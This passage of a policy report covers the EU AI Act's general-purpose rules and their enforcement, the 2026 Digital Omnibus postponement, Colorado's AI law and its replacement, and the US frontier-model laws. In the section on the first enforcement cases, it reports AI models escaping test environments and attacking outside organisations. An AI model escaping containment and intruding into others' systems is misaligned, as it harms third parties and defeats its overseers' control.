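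The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts finished late, and the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. On 18 July, the Commission adopted its guidelines on who had to comply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reported. Companies had only 15 days to study the guidelines before the rules applied.

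Most of the leading Western developers signed the code that summer, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them. Signing gives less protection than companies might have hoped. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

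The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, both on schedule despite the lack of standards. A code of practice was available as a substitute, though it was late and legally weaker than a standard. The high-risk rules, which the Commission had been preparing since 2021, also lacked standards but had no comparable substitute.

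### The first test of the enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and get access to their models for testing. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine providers that break the rules. The rules had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them.

The first cases arose from incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

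Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of a report by the broadcaster Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models ran in environments they could not escape from.

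This episode is evidence against the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had proposed. Under their plan, the governance body could have checked model cards and publicised suspected violations, but there would have been no sanctions at first. When voluntary disclosure did not give the office what it needed in 2026, it had a legal power it could use. The British institute had no such power and would have had to keep asking for the information.

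On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said it could open them that month or in January. On 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an investigation by that date.

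The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. The November 2023 draft excluded "research, development, and prototyping activities preceding the release on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model, and the final Act has a similar exclusion. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them.

The Commission could plausibly reply that the Act covers some of what a company does before release. The November draft required providers to assess risks from placing a model on the market or using it. The final Act adds risks from the model's "development", which would mean little if conduct before release could never count. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents might amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is easier to make about a model that the company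 has already released, or later releases, than about one it never releases.

### Haste and adjustability

Critics identified weaknesses in the chapter almost at once. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source AI (Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that the compute threshold would become outdated and asked whether the definition of systemic risk would miss dangers that smaller models share with the largest ones.

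Defenders of the threshold can answer that it was meant as a starting point. The Commission can change it, designate a dangerous model that falls below it, and accept that a harmless model above it is an exception. On this view, a rough number in 2024 was better than a precise one several years later. The argument is sound, but it depends on the Commission using these powers. The threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ through two years of enormous change in AI capabilities, which suggests either that the original choice was lucky or that adjusting it is harder in practice than on paper.

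Making the rules easier to update can also weaken their democratic legitimacy, because elected legislators decide less when more of the details depend on delegated acts, guidelines and a code written with industry. Benifei had this concern when he resisted moving the rules out of the law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, welcomed the move towards regulating AI before it causes harm but saw open questions about enforceability, democratic legitimacy and whether the rules would keep up with technology.

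The bigger weakness is that the Commission cannot change which activities the Act covers, which is the subject of the first serious dispute. It can adjust mostly numbers and methods, such as the compute threshold or the tests a provider should run. Haste only partly explains this weakness, because legislators had long agreed to protect research, and in 2023 few people expected a model under test to break into other companies' systems. More time might not have produced a better clause, and it might have produced no chapter at all, given the opposition of three of the EU's largest governments and the coming election.

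The chapter has nevertheless lasted better than its origins would suggest. Nobody has postponed it, weakened its duties or raised its threshold, so by this report's definition it has not been reversed. The strong legal basis that protects it also makes its mistakes hard to correct. If the Court of Justice, which reviews the Commission's fines, eventually decides that the research exemption covers escapes during testing, only a new EU law can close the gap.

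## The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

Parliament and the Council can pass an EU law quickly when enough of their members want it. In July 2026, just under two years after the AI Act came into force, they postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which had been the core of the Act since the first proposal in 2021. They did not postpone the chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators had added late.

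The EU postponed its high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission proposed this one on 19 November 2025, and it came into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The AI Act had taken more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force.

### From proposal to law

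The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the two sides had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it. They reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council did so on 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, has the June dates. The law took effect six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

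In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025), one of Parliament's former negotiators on the AI Act, pointed out that the Commission could have proposed the postponement separately, which might have taken only a couple of months to pass. Caroli warned that because the Commission had combined it with other changes, legislators would have to agree on the whole package by 2 August 2026, or the original rules would apply before companies and national authorities were ready.

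| Rules | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems within regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
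| At least one national "sandbox" per country, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

The postponement will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply, unless their developers later change the design significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to comply from the start. Systems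 meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### How the standards fell behind

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, for example that they must be accurate and that people must be able to oversee them. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into specific tests and procedures. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the Official Journal, systems that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

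Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. They set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, and the Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The first deadline was April 2025.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, partly to match the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. It also gave the two organisations up to two months to update their work programme, so the updated programme could arrive about a week before the standards were due.

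They missed that deadline too. In October 2025 the most advanced standard, on quality management, was still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which had been sent to national members for comment. The final version came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a "significant milestone". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the first request, and the standards on the other nine subjects were still unfinished.

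The European Commission could do little to speed up standard-setting. In a reply to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it described the process as private, "market driven and consensus-based". Its officials attend the meetings and check the results, but they have no vote and do not draft the text. The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominated the work. If so, some of the companies that would benefit from a delay had influence over how quickly the standards were written.

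Caroli argued that the lack of national authorities was a bigger obstacle than the late standards. The law requires these authorities, but companies may prove compliance without the standards, so the late standards do not fully explain the postponement. An industry representative told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Without them, countries could not approve the independent bodies that must check some high-risk systems before sale.

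When the Commission proposed the delay, it was also still preparing its own overdue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the requirements. The practical case for postponement was therefore strong, but EU institutions and governments had helped create it.

### Competitiveness and American pressure

The European Commission presented the postponement as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation, as well as a practical fix. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) begins with a commitment to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and reduce the burden of regulation. It estimates that the changes could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. The proposal was one of a series of simplification packages, which also covered corporate sustainability reporting, an area unrelated to the lack of AI standards.

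Companies wanted the delay as well. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* mentions "intense lobbying" to postpone the high-risk duties. On 10 November 2025, nine days before the proposal, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package did not change the timing of the AI rules. The standards had already been behind schedule for over a year, so the delay may have been a late political decision. But the Commission published two proposals, and the draft may have been of the other one, which mainly concerned data.

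The practical problems explain why some delay was attractive in 2025, but not why the Commission also wanted to relax duties that did not depend on standards, such as training staff to understand AI. Concern about competitiveness better explains those changes.

American officials pushed for lighter regulation, but the effect of that pressure on this law is harder to show. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, visited Brussels five days after the Commission published its proposal and linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. This may have strengthened the general case for lighter regulation. But most of the leading general-purpose models come from American companies, and the EU left the duties on those models in place and gave the AI Office more power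 over the same companies. American pressure therefore does not explain well which rules the EU postponed.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission had already abandoned the AI Liability Directive in 2025, which it had proposed in September 2022 to help people sue for harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault led to the harm, which is difficult without knowing how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to what its system did, unless the company proved otherwise.

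In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so in October. The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal reversed no existing rule. The Commission could withdraw a proposal by itself, but it needed Parliament and the Council to agree before it could postpone even one date in the AI Act, which is a regulation.

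A revised directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool can still rely on anti-discrimination law, but will not have the help the withdrawn directive would have offered. The Act's safeguards for such tools will not apply until December 2027.

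### What the omnibus tightened and loosened

The omnibus also made some rules stricter, so it was not simply a retreat.

| Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that creates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Tighter |
| AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office had general supervisory powers | The AI Office is the only enforcer, with some exceptions | More central |
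| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | Mostly national supervision | The AI Office is the only enforcer | More central |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Looser |
| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers low-risk | Registration in a public database | Registration with less information | Looser |
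| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add similar requirements by August 2028 | Moved |

The first ban covers "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. It also applies to general image generators if people can easily and repeatedly use them to produce such images and the provider has no adequate safeguards. People who use AI to make the images also violate the ban.

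The AI Office can now inspect the premises of companies under its supervision, copy their records and question their staff. It can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. The Commission had wanted to define these powers later in its own rules, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. A future Commission therefore cannot remove them without a new law.

The office's funding is less secure, as with the British and American institutes. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, and that it could move 15 of them from other work. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the annual budget.

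Parliament and the Council also blocked the Commission's plans to drop the registration duty completely and to replace companies' duty to train staff with a duty on governments to encourage training. They kept weaker versions of the registration and staff-training duties.

### Why the general-purpose rules kept their dates

Legislators postponed the older high-risk rules but kept the newer general-purpose chapter on schedule, the opposite of what one would expect if haste made rules fragile. Their only change to the general-purpose chapter in 2026 that came close to weakening it was to remove the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, which did not alter any company's duties.

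| | High-risk rules | General-purpose chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting before the political deal | 32 months | About six months, with the key clauses in the last weeks |
| Who must comply | Developers and users of AI in many industries | A much smaller group of model developers |
| Source of technical detail | Standards from private bodies | A code of practice organised by the AI Office |
| Enforcement | Mainly authorities in 27 countries | The Commission |
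| Status in November 2025 | Not yet in application | In application for three months |

The number of companies affected probably contributed to the postponement. The high-risk rules covered banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers, many of which have experienced lobbyists and close ties to national governments. The exemption for machinery fits this explanation, since a well-established industry got it after a dispute that held up the whole deal.

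A lack of standards cannot fully explain the postponement, because the general-purpose chapter had none either and relied on the code of practice instead. The Act let the Commission write "common specifications" for high-risk systems if standards were late, but the Commission did not write them in time. The outcome depended on whether anyone in government could finish the missing details without waiting for private committees.

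Central enforcement helped in a similar way. The Commission had to prepare one office for general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules needed working authorities across the EU, so one slow government could leave a gap. Parliament and the Council seem to have reached the same conclusion, since they moved more supervision to the AI Office.

The simplest explanation for why the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose duties is timing. By November 2025 the general-purpose duties already applied, and most leading Western developers had signed the code. Suspending the duties would have put companies that had prepared at a disadvantage to those that had not. The high-risk rules had not started, so postponing them could still save many companies money. Lawmakers had also allowed at least two years to prepare for the high-risk rules but only one for the general-purpose rules,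 so opponents of the general-purpose rules had less time to organise.

Timing does not fully explain why legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose chapter. The Commission's power to fine model developers did not begin until August 2026, so legislators could have postponed that too. One law is not enough evidence to tell which of these differences mattered most, because all of them favoured the general-purpose chapter. But the postponement shows that spending longer on drafting a rule is not enough to protect it from delay when its application depends on many slow organisations.

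### Too little change or too much

Some critics think the EU changed too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay only bought time, because the Act's faults lie in its design. A single set of standards has to work for healthcare, policing and education, and few bodies are qualified to check products under several laws at once. Raposo welcomes the nudifier ban as a good response to a specific problem, and wants the rest of the omnibus to follow that approach.

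The record on standards supports part of this argument. One of the ten subjects had a legally effective standard by October 2026, and by 6 December the remaining nine had less than a year before the first new deadline. But more time can help with some problems, such as setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay, under which the rules would start earlier if standards were ready. Caroli objected that this would give companies a reason to slow the standards down. Legislators chose fixed dates, which removes that incentive unless companies expect another postponement.

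Other critics see the omnibus as deregulation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis by nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now. The groups argue that people will have less protection in workplaces, schools and public services, where AI is already in use. They also object that the Commission did no proper impact assessment. The Commission had called its amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no real alternatives to compare. Caroli rejected the "technical" description because some amendments reopened hard-won compromises.

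"Deregulation" accurately describes some of the changes, but it is too broad for the whole law, since most high-risk duties remain as they were and the AI Office has gained powers. The groups have a stronger argument about precedent. They warn that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can use the preparation period as a second chance to weaken it.

The EU could change the high-risk rules again before they begin. The Commission plans to complete a "digital fitness check", a wider review of the EU's digital laws, in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. If it proposed further changes by mid-March and they passed as quickly as the omnibus, they could take effect shortly before the rules begin on 2 December.

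## American state laws changed before they took effect

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) was the closest American equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules. Legislators passed it in four weeks in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before any of its duties had applied. It is a good test of whether putting hastily made rules in a statute protects them from change. California, New York and Illinois wrote laws for the developers of the most powerful models, with different results.

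### Five weeks in Colorado

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. Both chambers had passed it by 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, 37 days after its introduction, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Rodriguez had drafted the bill with a Connecticut senator, who was sponsoring a matching one that other states could copy. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto the matching bill, so Rodriguez had to either drop his own or go first alone. He went ahead, although Polis's administration wanted a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

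The act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. The act presumed that they had taken reasonable care if they followed a list of steps, though the state could try to prove otherwise.

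Developers had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system, publish a summary of how they managed its risks, and report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They also had to tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human.

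Polis signed the bill despite objecting to its "complex compliance regime" and to state-by-state regulation in general. He asked Congress for a national approach that would override state rules. Some had speculated that he would veto the bill, but its duties would not begin until 1 February 2026, and he told reporters that this left "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The late start therefore probably helped persuade him to sign.

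The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, called the lawmaking "rushed". It complained that the definition of AI could cover all software, and that people could appeal any decision they disliked. Within a month, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had publicly promised to revise the act. They wanted to narrow the definition, require less disclosure in advance and rely more on investigations afterwards.

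### Two years of failed deals

That promise was hard to keep because the act was already law, and its opponents needed a majority to change it. Its supporters could wait for it to take effect.

Negotiations failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with a state budget shortfall, and put the AI act on its agenda. More than 150 lobbyists worked on four competing AI bills, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. It began to fall apart by Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their technology discriminates, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rodriguez then reduced his own bill, still titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", to a single change that moved the act's start date from 1 February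 to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

In October Polis appointed an 18-member task force, which met largely in private and unanimously agreed on a proposal in March 2026. Woodruff (2026) noted in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* that the format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had suggested.

On 9 April, before legislators could act on the proposal, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

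In a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules for it (StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026)). Three days later, a federal magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The act remained law, but Weiser's statement and the judge's procedural order had suspended its enforcement without a vote.

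### The replacement of May 2026

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The process took 13 days, about a third of the time the original had taken, because the interest groups had already settled the bill's contents. They urged legislators not to amend it, and legislators mostly complied.

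| Subject | Act of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk programmes, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Steps expected of deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Notice that AI is involved | Before the decision, with details of the system | Before the decision, with details only after a bad outcome |
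| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation |
| Start of duties | 1 February 2026, later 30 June | 1 January 2027 |

The 2024 act was mainly meant to prevent discrimination, and it required companies to look for bias before they used a system. Its replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination and mostly leaves individuals to find and challenge bad decisions afterwards. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong address or salary, but will struggle to show that a system treats a whole group unfairly, because that pattern is visible only across many decisions.

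Rodriguez had wanted to restore the impact assessments. He dropped them because start-ups and their investors objected and the deal might have collapsed, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called that the wrong choice, since assessments can catch bias before it harms anyone. Jim Samuel, a professor at Rutgers University, preferred the new approach. He argued that data will always contain human bias and that trying to adjust it would have unintended effects, so the best protection is to explain decisions to the people they affect. But a law can require both explanations and assessments, as the 2024 act did.

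Other changes look more like repairs to the original law. The replacement sets out how courts should divide fault between a developer and a deployer when someone sues under existing discrimination law, the kind of question that had ended the deal in August 2025. It also defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has the training and authority to overrule the system and does not simply accept its output. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026) that everybody had both lost and won.

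As of 20 November, the duties were still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Weiser must adopt detailed rules by the same day. At the time of a hearing in October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked him for at least 12 more months after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups including EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, pressed for stronger rules. Weiser's department had offered businesses only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

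### California, New York and Illinois

The laws on frontier developers apply to far fewer companies. Each requires those companies to guard against disasters, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, rather than against unfair decisions about individuals.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a risky setting.

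Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, put these measures into a new bill, SB 53. A draft of the bill also included outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

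New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
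|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of company or model size | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes its own safety framework | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes its own safety framework |
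| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Start | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

Both states gave up the power to stop a release and required disclosure instead. A $1 million fine is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, so these laws depend heavily on companies' concern for their reputations. The states still have more power than the British and American institutes, because a developer that refuses to publish a framework or report an incident breaks the law. Both laws also still use a compute threshold to define the models they cover.

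Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. California had removed that requirement from its own bill less than a year earlier. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, which gives companies another year to ask for changes.

### Federal attempts to override the states

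In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the House passed it as part of a budget bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium, although it could have blocked the AI law he had signed a year earlier. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

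President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that criticised Colorado's act specifically and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. He relied on lawsuits and financial pressure because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) saw the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado as consistent with this policy and with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026.

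The dispute over Colorado's law continued after its repeal. In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, the Trump administration cited the old ban on algorithmic discrimination in a new proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Only Congress could broadly override state laws. The large bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would override many state AI laws for three years, but Congress had not passed it by 6 December. A three-year override is easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium, because states could legislate again sooner if the federal rules proved weak.

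Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies sell the same AI systems across the country, and that conflicting state laws raise costs, especially for small firms that cannot afford a lawyer for every state. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* made this case after Polis signed the 2024 act. A large state can also set policy for the whole country in practice, although people in other states did not elect its legislators.

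State officials reply that Congress has passed no comparable rules, so a moratorium alone would remove state protections without replacing them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties made this argument against the 2025 proposal. They add that states have long handled much of consumer protection and often respond to new harms before Congress does.

The patchwork of state laws is a more serious problem for automated decisions than for frontier models. California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, and only to companies above certain thresholds of revenue or data. Colorado's apply to organisations of any size if a system materially influences the decision. An employer using the same hiring tool in both states could therefore have to comply in only one. The frontier model laws differ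 less, because New York deliberately copied most of California's. Illinois also requires audits, but a company that passes one does not have to build a different model for each state.

### The time between signature and start

A delayed start gives companies time to prepare and drafters time to correct mistakes, but it also gives opponents time to organise. In Colorado, the opponents made better use of that time. The act would take effect unless legislators voted otherwise, which helped its supporters defeat attempts to gut it in 2025 and probably won them a replacement rather than a plain repeal. But lobbyists returned as each deadline approached, and each postponement made the next one easier to request.

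The period before the act was due to take effect also gave legislators little chance to learn how it would work. No deployer ever had to complete an impact assessment under the 2024 act, so nobody could show how much one cost or how much discrimination it prevented. Legislators removed the assessments based on predictions. A delay lets drafters fix faults visible in the text, such as an unclear division of liability, but other faults appear only when people use the law. Had the act taken effect, companies already complying with it would also have had a reason to defend the assessments, as complying companies did with the EU's general-purpose rules.

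SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and its main duties have stayed in place. The short interval is only part of the explanation. SB 53 covers a handful of wealthy companies, several of which already published safety frameworks, while Colorado's act covered employers, banks, landlords and hospitals. California had also dropped the toughest provisions before SB 53 became law, through the veto of SB 1047 and the year of negotiation that followed, whereas Colorado argued over its act after it was signed.

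Governors are also more likely to insist on a long delay when a law is already contentious, so such laws would often change even if the delay itself did no harm. Polis might have vetoed Colorado's bill if it had taken effect within three months, so its supporters may have had to choose between a long, risky delay and no law. A staggered start could have reduced the risk. If the simple duty to notify people had begun in 2024 and the assessments in 2026, at least part of the act would have been in force when lobbyists began pushing to change it.

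## The summits and the international network of institutes

International declarations on AI are not legally binding, so a government that loses interest in one can simply stop acting on it, whereas Colorado's legislators had to vote before they could postpone or replace their AI act. Four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 produced only non-binding declarations and led to a network of government institutes that has no treaty behind it. The summits turned away from safety within 15 months of the first one. The network dropped "safety" from its name about a year after its launch, though the technical work changed less than the language used to describe it.

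### Four summits, four agendas

| Place and date | Title | Who signed the main text | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The main subject |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of ten countries and the EU. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text, without China | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusivity |
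| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China but not Britain or the United States | One priority among several |
| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the United States, Britain and China | Part of one of seven "pillars" |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as particular concerns. Despite these warnings, the governments made only mild commitments to study the risks together, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024, and they accepted that their national rules might differ.

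Britain also commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. It became the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by experts from many countries, and may outlast everything else the Bletchley summit produced. A new edition came out in 2026, and staff of the British institute still help run its secretariat.

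Seoul had the most specific agenda of the four. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers affirmed the need to cooperate on AI governance. They agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks, such as evading human oversight, would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. AI companies made separate safety commitments at the same summit.

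Governments set no such thresholds in Paris nine months later. In the Paris statement (CNW, 2025), participants focused on the public interest, digital divides between countries and the UN's development goals. They praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, but safety was now one of many topics. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from the safety framing but thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance.

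China signed the statement, but Britain and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. The American delegation gave no formal explanation, though Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech. He also warned, DW reported, that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

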